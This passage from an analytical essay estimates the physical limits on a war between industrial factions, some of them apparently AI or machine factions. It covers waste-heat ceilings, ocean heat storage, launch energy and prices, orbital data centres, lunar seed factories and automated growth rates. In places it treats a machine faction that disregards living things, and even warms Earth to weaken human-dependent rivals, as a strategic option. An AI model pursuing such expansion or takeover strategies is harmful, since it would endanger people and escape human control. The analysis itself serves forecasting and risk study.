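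Naudé also says, wrongly, that growth powered entirely by clean, renewable energy would boil the oceans. The scenario needs 2.2 × 10¹⁷ W, which is more than all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Murphy calculated on his blog, Do the Math, that ordinary solar panels on all the world's land would deliver about 7 × 10¹⁵ W, a thirtieth of that amount. Only fusion or power from space could supply the rest. Murphy told UC San Diego, his university, that the extrapolation was unrealistic and that he meant it to show why past growth in energy use can't continue forever.

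A surface temperature of 100 °C also wouldn't mean the oceans had boiled away. Heating all the seawater to boiling point and turning it into steam takes about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules. Naudé's waste heat would take more than 500 years to supply that much, even if none of it escaped to space. The deuterium in the sea could provide more than 4,000 times the energy needed, so there is enough fuel, but nobody could boil the oceans away in a war lasting a few years.

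The shortest countdown, 6.5 years, comes from *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026). They put Earth's present energy imbalance, the amount by which absorbed sunlight exceeds outgoing heat, at 1.36 W/m², or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. Global warming has about 0.3 °C left before it reaches 1.5 °C, and they estimate that this much warming requires 1.42 × 10²³ joules. At the present imbalance, that heat would build up in 6.5 years, after which they expect ecosystems to collapse irreversibly.

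But the energy imbalance is almost entirely solar energy trapped by greenhouse gases. All human energy use releases only about 3 per cent as much heat, and AI's share of that is tiny. Zhu and Zhu call the whole imbalance waste heat, so their countdown measures ordinary global warming and would run at nearly the same speed if nobody used AI. Scientists also don't expect ecosystems everywhere to collapse at 1.5 °C. The paper's most useful figure here is the heat needed to warm the upper ocean by one degree, which helps show how much heat the sea could absorb in a war.

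*Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) lists heat as one of several barriers to AI growth, without giving a number, and points out that carbon-free energy would only postpone the problem. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that fundamental physical limits are too distant to prevent AI from causing explosive economic growth this century. Both may be right, because an industry could grow two-hundredfold (fewer than eight doublings), which is explosive by any normal standard, before it reached the ceiling for life.

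### How hot machines could run

A faction with no interest in living things might let Earth become much hotter. At 400 K (127 °C), a bare, dry surface would radiate 1,450 W/m², or 7.4 × 10¹⁷ W over the whole planet. Subtracting the sunlight that Earth absorbs leaves about 6 × 10¹⁷ W for waste heat, some 150 times the ceiling for life.

Earth isn't dry, so a faction could use hardly any of that room. *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025), which argues that planets of molten rock can escape the limit, reviews earlier models of planets wrapped in steam. In one, heat escapes to space at a steady 276 W/m² or so while the surface warms from 563 to 1,750 K. Another gives 293 W/m² for surfaces as hot as 1,900 K. A wet planet at 400 K would therefore shed little more heat than one at 320 K, and machines would melt before the surface got hot enough to radiate much more.

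For a faction that cares only about machines, the second ceiling is therefore the 2 to 3 × 10¹⁶ W at which a runaway greenhouse effect begins, five to eight times the ceiling for life. Removing Earth's water would raise this second ceiling, but boiling the sea would leave the steam in the atmosphere, where it traps the most heat. Lifting all the water away from Earth would take at least 8.5 × 10²⁸ joules, the output of a 10¹⁷ W industry over 27,000 years.

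Even below the runaway threshold, heat would make machines less productive. A power station that takes in steam at 800 K and releases its waste heat at 300 K can turn at most 62.5 per cent of its heat into work. If it has to release the heat at 400 K, the maximum falls to 50 per cent. Chips also leak more current and fail sooner when they run hot.

Computing also has a minimum energy cost that rises with temperature. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information, the smallest unit a computer stores, must release at least this much heat:

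E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. *Landauer's bound* is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K and 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ at 400 K, a third more. Present chips use about 100,000 times the minimum, according to Zhu and Zhu, so this difference hardly matters for them.

For computers close to the Landauer bound, the best temperature depends on whether the planet is wet. On a dry world, the heat the surface can radiate rises as T⁴ and the energy needed to erase each bit rises as T, so the number of bits that computers can erase each second rises as T³. Warming the surface from 300 to 400 K would more than double that number. On a wet world near the runaway limit, the same warming would let hardly any more heat escape, but erasing each bit would still take a third more energy, so computers could erase about a quarter fewer bits each second.

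Naudé cites Landauer's bound as proof that efficiency can't free AI from the heat limit, since the number of calculations would keep growing. This is correct in the long run, but if current chips use 100,000 times as much energy as the bound requires and computing doubles every two years, better chips could absorb the growth for about 33 years with no increase in heat. For two factions under the same heat limit, better chip design could be worth far more than more territory. Designs that avoid erasing bits could in principle use less energy than the bound, though nobody has built one that is useful on a large scale.

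### Shades, radiators and the ocean

A faction could offset waste heat by blocking sunlight. Offsetting 10¹⁶ W would mean blocking about 8 per cent of it. Blocking all of it would allow the faction to release 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W without any warming, but would end photosynthesis and solar power on the ground. *The Runaway Greenhouse* describes reducing absorbed sunlight as the only useful way to prevent a runaway greenhouse.

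Balbi and Lingam list several ways to offset waste heat, including reflective particles in the upper atmosphere and shades in space. Particles would be quicker to deploy. At their peak, the particles from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo blocked roughly 3 W/m² of sunlight. A faction that released 10¹⁶ W of heat would need the effect of more than six such eruptions, and would have to keep replacing the particles.

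A shade would sit between Earth and the Sun, about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. Blocking 8 per cent of the sunlight would take more than 12 million square kilometres of material, an area larger than Canada. That material would intercept about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ W of sunlight, more than the waste heat it was meant to offset. A faction able to build the shade could put solar panels and computers in the same place, where they would release their heat into space. The shade would also be an obvious target in a war, and losing it would expose the faction's industry on Earth to the full warming.

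Radiators above most of the water vapour could send heat straight to space, but they would have to stand or float more than 10 kilometres up. At 400 K, the upper face of a radiator emits 1,450 W/m², so 10¹⁶ W would need about 7 million square kilometres of radiators, nearly the area of Australia. If water carried the heat up and cooled by 100 degrees in the radiators, the pipes would have to move 24 million tonnes a second, about twenty times the flow of all the world's rivers. A satellite can also radiate straight to space, and it produces its heat next to its radiators.

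Hotter radiators could be much smaller. An article in The Space Review describes hypothetical fountains of molten salt that glow with humanity's waste heat. At 1,000 K, the necessary area falls to about 180,000 square kilometres. But moving heat from a cool factory to a hot radiator requires a pump. For every joule removed from a factory at 300 K, the pump would need at least 2.3 joules of work, which the radiator would also have to emit. The article also suggests pumping the heat into Earth's core, but the core is at roughly 5,000 K, so each joule would take at least 16 joules of work.

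The ocean is the only one of these options that already exists. The temperatures in the first table are those that Earth would eventually reach, after decades or centuries, because water takes so long to warm up. A faction that expected to win within a year could run far above the ceiling and leave the heat in the sea. For an industry that releases 10¹⁷ W, about 5,000 times humanity's energy use, a year works out like this:

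- 10¹⁷ W × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds = 3.2 × 10²⁴ J
- Upper ocean, at Zhu and Zhu's 4.76 × 10²³ J per degree: 6.6 K
- Whole ocean, at 5.7 × 10²⁴ J per degree: 0.6 K

Zhu and Zhu's figure corresponds to about the top 320 metres of the ocean. The whole-ocean figure uses Nachtrieb and Smith's volume of seawater. Both results assume that none of the extra heat escapes to space during the year. This is nearly true, because an ocean 6.6 K warmer would radiate away only a few per cent of that heat. At 10¹⁶ W, the upper ocean would warm by 0.7 K in a year.

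The damage would depend on how deep the heat went. Warm water floats, and if the heat stayed in the top 100 metres, that layer would warm by 21 K. Spreading the heat through the whole ocean would mean pumping cold water up from the depths. If each cubic metre warmed by 20 K, the pumps would have to move about a thousand times the flow of all the world's rivers. Heat released into the air would do damage much sooner, since 10¹⁷ W can warm the entire atmosphere by 1 K in 14 hours. To store its heat in the ocean, a faction would therefore have to build on coasts or at sea and cool its machines with seawater.

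A faction could probably fight for a year at 10¹⁶ W without changing the planet's average temperature much. At 10¹⁷ W, warming would pass the 6 K threshold for life within the year, although the faction's machines could still work. After the fighting stopped, the upper ocean would take about 25 years to lose most of the heat, assuming the usual climate feedbacks.

### Why enemies would not hold back

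Winds and currents spread heat around the planet, so each faction gets all the benefit of its own industry but only part of the harm. Suppose two factions each release 2 × 10¹⁵ W, so that their combined heat reaches the ceiling for life. If one doubles its industry, the eventual warming rises from about 6 K to about 9 K. Both suffer the extra 3 K, but the faction that expanded is now twice as strong as its rival. If the rival had expanded instead, the first faction would have suffered the same heat and been the weaker side. Each therefore does better by expanding, whatever the other does, although both would prefer the cooler planet.

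War makes this worse than an ordinary dispute over pollution because a faction gains by harming its enemy, whereas trading partners lose something when they harm each other. A faction with heat-resistant machines, or with much of its industry already in space, might want Earth to warm if its enemy depended on crops, rivers and human workers. A faction that protected its human population would have to stop at about 4 × 10¹⁵ W of waste heat, while a rival without one could go five times higher.

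Some of the harm from waste heat falls on the faction that releases it. Factories releasing 10¹⁶ W from 1 per cent of Earth's surface would emit nearly 2,000 W/m² there, more than the strongest sunlight. Their owner would have to spread them out or find a great deal of cooling water long before the planet as a whole was in danger. An agreement to limit heat would be fairly easy to check, because satellites can detect hot installations and measure the radiation leaving Earth. Enforcing it would be harder, because a faction that broke it would gain strength at once, while the ocean would delay most of the warming until after the war.

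Zhu and Zhu suggest that states that run out of places to put their waste heat will fight for more. Conquest would give them land and cooling water, but it would not increase how much heat Earth can radiate. A faction near that limit could make room to grow by destroying an enemy power plant, but not by capturing the plant and keeping it running.

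## Leaving Earth: the gravity well, launch prices and computing in orbit

A faction near the heat ceiling could keep growing by moving industry off the planet, because a satellite radiates its waste heat straight to space. The faction would first have to lift its machines out of Earth's gravity, and people often expect machines to stay on Earth and fight over it because of what that would cost. Physics fixes the energy required, but energy is a very small part of today's launch costs.

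### Energy needed to leave Earth and the Moon

The *gravity well* of a planet or moon is the energy that someone must supply to lift a mass away from it. For each kilogram that leaves for good, the minimum is:

E = gR

Here g is the gravity at the surface (9.8 metres per second squared on Earth) and R is the radius in metres. Earth's well is 63 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram. The Moon has a sixth of Earth's surface gravity and about a quarter of its radius, so the Moon's well is 2.8 MJ per kilogram.

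Reaching a low orbit 550 kilometres up takes about 34 MJ per kilogram. Of that, 5 MJ raises the kilogram to that height and 29 MJ accelerates it to 7.6 kilometres per second, fast enough to keep falling around Earth instead of back to the ground.

These are modest amounts of energy. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 34 MJ of electricity costs less than a dollar. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 50 MJ of electricity, so in principle it takes less energy to put an aluminium part in orbit than to make the metal.

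### Why rockets use ten times the minimum

A rocket moves forward by throwing exhaust backward, and it has to carry everything it is going to throw. Early in the flight, most of the fuel it burns goes into lifting the rest of the fuel. The rocket equation gives the resulting weight:

m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/vₑ)

Here m₀ is the mass before the engines fire, m₁ is the mass afterwards, Δv is the change in speed and vₑ is the speed of the exhaust. Reaching low orbit takes a Δv of about 9.3 km/s, which includes the speed lost to gravity and air resistance on the way up. Burning methane with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 3.5 km/s. The ratio m₀/m₁ is therefore about 14, so each kilogram that reaches orbit requires about 14 kilograms on the launch pad. Much of what reaches orbit is the rocket's own tanks and engines.

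SpaceX's Starship, a two-stage rocket still in testing, is designed to carry 150 to 200 tonnes of cargo. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost study by a research group that works on the consequences of advanced AI, puts its propellant at 4,500 tonnes per launch. About 980 tonnes of that is methane, which releases 50 MJ per kilogram:

- 980,000 kg × 50 MJ/kg = 4.9 × 10¹³ J per launch
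- 4.9 × 10¹³ J ÷ 150,000 kg of cargo = about 330 MJ/kg

This is about ten times the physical minimum. Producing the liquid oxygen adds roughly another tenth. A faction with no natural gas could make methane from water and carbon dioxide, but would use about twice as much energy.

A spacecraft in low orbit needs another 3.2 km/s to escape Earth, so more than half its mass must be propellant when it sets out. Starship uses nearly all its propellant getting to orbit and would have to refuel there to go further. Jalopnik's *SpaceX Is Already Thinking About The Next Generation Of Starship* gives 22 refuellings for a trip to the Moon, or about 15 with the larger version SpaceX plans next. SpaceX had not yet shown that it could refuel a ship in orbit when Starship first reached orbit in September 2026, according to *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*.

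Leaving the Moon is much easier. A rocket there needs only about a kilogram of propellant for each kilogram it sends away. Since the Moon has no air, a long electric track could also throw cargo into space without a rocket, using little more than the minimum energy.

### How long a solar array takes to repay its launch

Forethought estimates that the solar array on SpaceX's newest communications satellites produces 91 watts per kilogram. Dividing the launch energy by 91 watts gives the time the array must run to replace it. For a kilogram lifted to low orbit at the physical minimum:

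34,000,000 J ÷ 91 W = 374,000 seconds, or 4.3 days

| Journey | Energy per kilogram | Time for the array to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| Low orbit, physical minimum | 34 MJ | 4.3 days |
| Low orbit, Starship with 150 tonnes of cargo | 330 MJ | 42 days |
| Low orbit, Starship with 200 tonnes of cargo | 245 MJ | 31 days |
| Escape from Earth, physical minimum | 63 MJ | 8 days |
| Escape from the Moon, physical minimum | 2.8 MJ | 9 hours |

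Even 42 days is only about 2 per cent of the five years that Forethought expects the array to last, so gravity doesn't make solar power in space a waste of energy.

An orbital solar array takes longer than solar power on the ground to generate the energy spent on it. Launching the array on Starship takes 3.6 MJ for each watt it produces, before counting the energy needed to make it. Binder estimated that a whole ground system, with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of cable, would take 0.9 MJ per watt, which it would generate in about ten days. A faction that needed more power within a few months would do better to build on the ground, as long as it had spare land and could still release more heat.

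### Launch prices

In early 2026 it cost about $1,500 to put a kilogram into low orbit, more than a thousand times the price of the minimum energy needed to get it there. Most of the money pays for rockets that fly only once or a few times, and for the people who build and operate them. Forethought estimated how far reuse could bring the price down, assuming that a Starship costs $90 million to build, with $60 million for the booster (the lower stage) and $30 million for the ship (the upper stage).

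| Scenario | Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Cost per launch | Cargo | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 1 | 1 | $95 million | 200 t | $475 |
| Booster reuse only | 10 | 1 | $41 million | 180 t | $228 |
| Early full reuse | 10 | 10 | $14 million | 150 t | $93 |
| Full reuse, as reliable as Falcon | 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | 150 t | $51 |
| Better than Falcon | 50 | 50 | $4.8 million | 150 t | $32 |
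| Most optimistic | 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | 150 t | $19 |

Falcon 9 is SpaceX's main rocket today, and only its booster is reusable. One booster has flown more than 30 times, although about 15 flights is typical. Reusing more of a rocket reduces the cargo it can carry, because each stage that returns must keep some fuel for landing.

Reuse can't bring these prices below the cost of propellant and ground operations. Forethought estimates that one launch takes $900,000 of propellant and perhaps $1.1 million of ground operations, or $13 per kilogram of cargo with a 150-tonne load and $10 with 200 tonnes. More than half of this "propellant floor" is the cost of running the launch site. The propellant alone costs $4.50 to $6 per kilogram of cargo.

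### Starship in late 2026

When Forethought did its analysis, Starship had flown 11 times without delivering anything to orbit. It first reached orbit on its fourteenth flight, on 28 September 2026, and released 26 communications satellites of about two tonnes each. One engine failed on the way up. TelecomTV's *SpaceX deploys V3 Starlink satellites as Starship reaches orbit* reports that SpaceX cut the flight from ten hours to three as a precaution and brought the ship down in the Pacific.

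The fifteenth flight, on 13 and 14 November, went better. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) reports that the ship released another 26 satellites and returned after about 22 and a half hours to Texas, where mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it. SpaceX had never caught a ship before. The booster ran low on fuel, and SpaceX lost it over the Gulf of Mexico.

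Catching a ship is necessary to reach the lower prices in the table, but those prices also depend on flying it again. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX will retire 1st Starship upper stage ever caught by 'chopsticks'*, reports that SpaceX will put the first ship it caught on display. Elon Musk, who runs the company, said it could probably have flown again after "a few weeks of refurbishment". Forethought's slow scenario assumes only six days between flights.

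SpaceX has caught three Starship boosters and flown two of them again, but lost both on later flights. Jalopnik counts four stages recovered out of thirty launched, and none of the four is a booster of the current version. Even the second row of the table requires a booster to fly ten times, which no Starship booster has done, and no ship has flown twice.

Starship's first two orbital flights also carried only about 52 tonnes each. At $95 million per flight, Forethought's figure for a rocket that flies once, the price would be about $1,800 per kilogram, slightly more than the price in early 2026.

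SpaceX wants to launch about 10,000 Starships a year by 2030. The company's record for a year is 165 orbital flights, set by Falcon 9 in 2025, when it made half of the world's orbital launches. Regulators would also have to approve the increase. In May, Forethought put the approved limit at 145 Starship launches a year from all sites. Tesla Mag's *Starship vol 16* (2026) reports that the American aviation authority is reviewing a plan for up to 100 a year from Texas alone. It also reports that, by 1 December, SpaceX had not announced a date for Starship's sixteenth flight.

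### Plans for computers in orbit

An *orbital data centre* is computing hardware on satellites that run on sunlight and shed their heat through radiators. The satellites use the electricity where they generate it and send only data back to Earth.

Several companies have begun testing the idea. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in 2025. It eventually wants to build large stations by docking modules of about 40 megawatts to a central spine. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for tight clusters of satellites carrying its own AI chips, and it has since launched a test satellite. A Chinese project, the Three-Body Computing Constellation, has 12 satellites in orbit and has run an AI model on them.

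SpaceX has by far the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company describing them as a first step towards a civilisation that can harness "the Sun’s full power".

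The FCC approved SpaceX's application on 25 November, over objections from Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. Opponents worried about collisions and about satellites that fail before SpaceX can dispose of them safely (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026). SpaceX must have the first satellite in orbit by November 2033 and the whole constellation by November 2040 (Neenan, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026).

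SpaceX hopes to start much sooner. Its stock-market filing in May gave 2028 as the earliest date for the first satellites, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. The company now expects to launch one in 2027, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026). Nvidia has designed a rack for these satellites that fits 72 of its newest AI processors into a third of the space of the version for ground data centres.

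Even a million satellites would be a small industry for a machine faction. If each one ran 100 kilowatts of computing, together they would use 10¹¹ W, about half a per cent of humanity's present energy use. Satellites of this kind last about five years, so SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 a year to maintain the constellation. Starship can carry 60 of the company's newest communications satellites. If it carried the same number of computing satellites, maintaining the constellation would take more than 3,300 flights a year.

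### The cost of computing in orbit and on the ground

Analysts have priced computing in orbit more carefully than any other industry that might leave Earth. Its main attraction is sunlight. Some orbits follow the line between day and night and stay in sunlight about 95 per cent of the time. A solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on the ground, and it needs no batteries for the night.

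Forethought works out when that advantage pays for the launch. An array that supplies one kilowatt continuously for five years costs $1,198 and weighs 17.56 kilograms. On the ground, solar panels with batteries and a gas turbine for bad weather cost $5,590 for the same kilowatt. The two are equal when the launch price p, in dollars per kilogram, satisfies:

1,198 + 17.56p = 5,590

This gives p = $250. Without gas, the ground system would need enough batteries to last through several cloudy days and would cost $20,307. Space would then be cheaper at any launch price below about $1,090. If batteries fell to less than a third of their present price, the threshold would still be $519. The comparison therefore depends heavily on access to gas, which a faction at war might lose.

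A data centre needs much more than power, so Forethought also compared the full cost of running one gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) of computing for five years. All six scenarios include the same $25.6 billion for computing hardware, which the last column subtracts.

| Scenario | Total for five years | Everything except computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
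| Ground, solar and batteries only | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Ground, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg, hardware 17 per cent lighter | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg, hardware 54 per cent lighter | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

Computing in orbit becomes competitive with computing on the ground when launch prices fall to around $100 per kilogram. The cheapest orbital case costs 18 per cent less than the cheapest ground case overall, and less than half as much excluding computing hardware. Forethought concludes that orbit probably won't hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but could account for much of the new computing capacity built in the decade after. These forecasts assume that AI does not transform the economy in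 the meantime.

#### Cooling

Data centres in orbit could cool themselves by radiating heat from panels, although critics often argue that they would overheat in a vacuum. Forethought calculates that a panel painted white radiates a net 633 watts per square metre at 20 °C, counting both faces and subtracting the sunlight it absorbs. At 40 °C it radiates 866 watts. One gigawatt of computers would need about 1.6 square kilometres of panels at 20 °C.

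In this calculation, Forethought wrongly assumes that the paint reflects Earth's infrared radiation as well as it reflects sunlight. A surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. Correcting the error lowers the 633 watts by about 50, or 8 per cent, which doesn't change the conclusion.

The radiators' weight is less certain. Those on the International Space Station, a 1990s design, shed about 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought expects thin carbon-fibre panels to shed 175 to 360, but nobody has flown such panels at close to the necessary scale. If they perform as expected, cooling makes up 2 to 5 per cent of the total cost, less than on the ground. If engineers couldn't improve on the old design, the radiators would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, or $1.7 billion at $50.

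The consulting firm BCG is more pessimistic and names cooling as one of the two main bottlenecks. It gives 400 square metres of radiator for a 100-kilowatt satellite, while Forethought's figure works out at 158. But BCG also expects that, within five to ten years, lighter radiators will reduce the area by up to 30 per cent and better coolant loops will take off another 40 per cent of what remains, which would bring it down to 168 square metres. The two estimates therefore differ mainly on how soon a radiator of about that size will be possible.

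#### Failed chips and radiation

Technicians replace failed chips in data centres on the ground but not in orbit, where the panels and radiators that served a failed chip go to waste. Forethought bases its failure rate on a Meta cluster of 16,384 H100 chips that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. It assumes that 9 per cent of chips fail each year, so 62 per cent would still work after five years. To cover the loss, it adds 38 per cent to the cost of launch and of all hardware except chips.

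That may be too much. Averaged over the five years, about 80 per cent of the chips would be working, and a faction that cared about total computing could make up the difference with about 25 per cent more satellites. Forethought also makes the solar array 50 per cent larger than it initially needs to be, because the panels lose 8 per cent of their output each year. But the chips would fail at nearly the same rate, so demand for power would fall along with supply. Forethought notes that it didn't model this saving.

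Radiation could raise the failure rate. BCG says unprotected electronics in low orbit can fail within 30 to 50 days. Forethought cites tests in which Google exposed one of its AI chips to a proton beam. The chip suffered no permanent failure at 20 times the dose it would receive over five years in orbit behind ten millimetres of aluminium, but its memory began to malfunction at 2.7 times that five-year dose. The tests are better evidence than BCG's unsupported figure, but they covered only a few chips. Shielding is also cheap. Forethought estimates that a shell 20 millimetres thick, for a satellite with $9 million worth of chips, would cost $200,000 to launch at $500 per kilogram.

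#### Links between satellites

Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometres, far too little for training. Google plans to fly satellites a kilometre or less apart, which might allow 1,000 to 2,000 gigabits per second for each pair of transmitters. The satellites would have to hold a dense formation and keep their lasers aimed at one another. Starcloud's docked modules would avoid this problem, but nobody has assembled anything like them in space.

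Running a finished model in orbit is much easier than training one there, because one satellite can answer a request without exchanging data with the others. Forethought and BCG both expect this to be the main use of computers in orbit. A faction could therefore run many of its AI workers in space fairly early, while continuing to train their successors on the ground.

#### Why BCG's estimate is higher

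BCG estimates that computing in orbit would now cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as on the ground. It puts the 20-year cost of one megawatt of computing at $660 million to $750 million in orbit and $230 million to $300 million on Earth. On what BCG calls a realistic path, the ratio falls to about 1.5 within a decade. With the full benefits of Starship and larger satellites, it falls to between 1.1 and 1.2.

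Much of the disagreement between BCG and Forethought comes from the launch prices they assume. Forethought's figures imply that its heaviest satellites weigh about 44,000 tonnes per gigawatt. Launching them at today's $1,500 per kilogram instead of $250 would add about $76 billion per gigawatt, including the allowance for failed chips. That would bring the total to $124 billion, a little over three times the cost on the ground. At present launch prices, Forethought's model is therefore slightly less favourable to orbit than BCG's.

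BCG's ratio of 1.5 also assumes that launch prices fall by only 67 per cent, to about $500 per kilogram. Elsewhere in the article, BCG expects about $100 and thinks the necessary rockets could be fully ready within two years. Its ratio of 1.1 to 1.2 is therefore a fairer comparison with Forethought's result of about 0.95 at $100.

Most of the remaining gap seems to come from chips. BCG says they make up about half the cost in orbit, which is at least $330 million per megawatt over 20 years and more than it allows for an entire data centre on the ground. Forethought's hardware bill over the same period would be about $100 million. BCG must be counting many more chips in orbit, or much more expensive ones, probably partly because it expects some failures to force an operator to retire a whole satellite, including its working chips. Its baseline failure rate is 30 per cent, and cutting that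 to 10 per cent lowers the ratio from 1.8 to 1.5.

Launch accounts for only about a fifth of BCG's estimated cost of computing in orbit, so even free launches would only reduce today's ratio to between 2 and 2.4. If BCG is right, reliable satellites matter more than cheap launches. The test satellites now in orbit are too few and too new to settle the question.

### A faction with robot labour and no permits to seek

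Both studies describe companies that pay wages and taxes and wait for official approval. A machine faction at war would do little of this, which would change the costs on both sides of the comparison.

| Cost today | Side | For a machine faction |
|---|---|---|
| Land prices, building permits, taxes, waits for a grid connection | Ground | Vanish |
| Wages for operators and repair crews | Ground | Vanish, but robots and spare parts are still needed |
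| Launch licences and limits on the number of flights | Orbit | Vanish |
| Wages for building and launching rockets | Orbit | Vanish, but factories and launch pads are still needed |
| Equipment that dead chips leave idle | Orbit | Shrinks if robots can make repairs in orbit |
| Batteries or gas for nights and cloudy days | Ground | Remain |
| Propellant | Orbit | Remains |
| Chips | Both | Remain |

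One of the best reasons for companies to put data centres in orbit is to avoid grid delays and local opposition. In many parts of the United States, connecting a new data centre to the grid can take up to five years, and by mid-2025 local opposition had blocked or delayed projects worth more than $98 billion. A faction that ignored landowners and planning boards would not have this reason to leave Earth, because it could build just as freely on the ground. xAI, an AI company, brought in its own generators and had a large data centre in Memphis running in 122 days.

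Robot labour would favour orbit, because rockets are expensive mainly for the work that goes into them. An empty Starship is roughly 400 tonnes of mostly stainless steel. It costs $90 million to build, but the raw metal is worth perhaps $2 million. Making that much steel takes about 2 × 10¹³ J, less than half the energy in the propellant for one flight. A rocket used only once can also carry 200 tonnes instead of 150. Counting both steel and propellant, throwing the rocket away would use about 350 MJ per kilogram of cargo, nearly the same as reusing it.

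Reuse might therefore matter much less to a machine faction, although Forethought's whole case depends on it. With enough factories, the faction could build disposable rockets, but those factories would then not be making weapons or more factories. Reuse would still have some advantage because it saves the energy used to make engines and shape the steel, which the estimate leaves out.

BCG thinks repair robots could make satellites last two or three times as long, but rates the technology as more than ten years away because too few customers want it yet. A faction with capable robots and thousands of satellites would have both the means and the demand. Repairs could then remove much of the penalty for failed chips, and much of the difference between BCG's and Forethought's estimates.

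Without wages or permits, energy and time are better measures than dollars. Forethought's heaviest satellites would have to run for about five and a half months to produce as much energy as Starship burned to launch them. BCG's are lighter, at about 20,000 tonnes per gigawatt, and would need about two and a half months. A data centre on the ground needs no launch energy. However, Forethought spreads the cost of ground buildings and power plants over 20 years, which a faction that expected to lose them within two years could not do.

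On these figures, a faction in a war lasting months would do better to expand on the ground than in orbit until land, cooling water or the heat ceiling becomes the limit. Even the heat ceiling for life is far above present energy use, so most of a faction's early growth could take place on Earth.

### Lifting only a seed factory

The case against leaving Earth looks strongest if the whole industry has to be launched from the ground. Generating a petawatt of power, equal to less than 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the planet, would require 11 billion tonnes of solar arrays at 91 watts per kilogram. Starship would need more than 70 million flights to lift them, or over 7,000 years even at 10,000 flights a year.

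A faction could instead make the arrays on the Moon or an asteroid. From Earth, it would only have to launch a *seed factory*, the smallest set of machines that can build more of itself from local material. A kilogram of panels made from lunar rock would need 2.8 MJ to leave the Moon, and could generate that much energy in nine hours of sunlight.

A NASA study in 1980 sketched a 100-tonne seed factory for the Moon. If a Starship can land 100 tonnes there after 22 refuelling flights, delivering it would take 23 launches and about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ J, as much energy as humanity uses in a minute. Energy would hardly matter even for a much larger seed, but the number of flights might:

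| Mass of the seed factory | Starship launches | Time at 165 launches a year | Time at 10,000 launches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 23 | 7 weeks | less than a day |
| 10,000 tonnes | 2,300 | 14 years | 12 weeks |
| 1 million tonnes | 230,000 | 1,400 years | 23 years |

The times leave out the journey and any losses to enemy fire, which could be heavy because satellites and launch sites are easy to attack. They also assume the seed can make everything it needs. Chips are the hardest part to make but among the lightest to carry, so a faction could keep sending them from Earth while it built heavy panels, radiators and frames on the Moon. It would also have to import carbon and nitrogen, and probably copper. An enemy could stop the lunar industry from growing by cutting off these supplies, unless the industry could already replace them.

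No one has built a seed factory, so estimates of its mass are guesses. If it weighs hundreds of tonnes, Earth's gravity would delay a well-equipped faction by weeks at most. If it weighs a million tonnes, the faction would probably have to win on Earth before it could build much anywhere else.

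## How fast industry could grow on Earth and in space

The mass of a seed factory affects how soon a faction can start building in space, but the strength the faction gains during a war depends much more on how fast the factory copies itself. Suppose two factions start out equal. One has only Earth, which limits its industry to 300 times its starting size, but it doubles every month. The other can expand across the solar system but doubles once a year. After eight months the first has grown 256-fold and the second by about 60 per cent. The second would need more than eight years to catch up, so the extra sunlight available in space would make no difference to a war that ended before then.

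Fast copying also makes up for a small start, since a faction a thousand times smaller than its enemy is only about ten doublings behind. It also protects against bombing, because an industry shrinks only if the enemy destroys more than half of it in each doubling time. The enemy would have to do that every year to shrink an industry that doubles yearly, but every month if it doubles monthly. The growth estimates below don't account for enemy attacks.

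### Three stages of automated growth

Davidson and Hadshar divide the growth of an automated industry into three stages.

| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People who follow instructions from AI systems | A single gain of about tenfold in output |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots that build more robots and factories | Doubling in about a year at first, then faster |
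| Nanotechnology | Machines built on the scale of atoms | Doubling in days or weeks |

The tenfold gain comes from raising ordinary workers to the standard of the best (about 2x), running every firm as well as the top firms (3x), and moving office workers into manual jobs (2x). It happens only once, so it has no doubling time.

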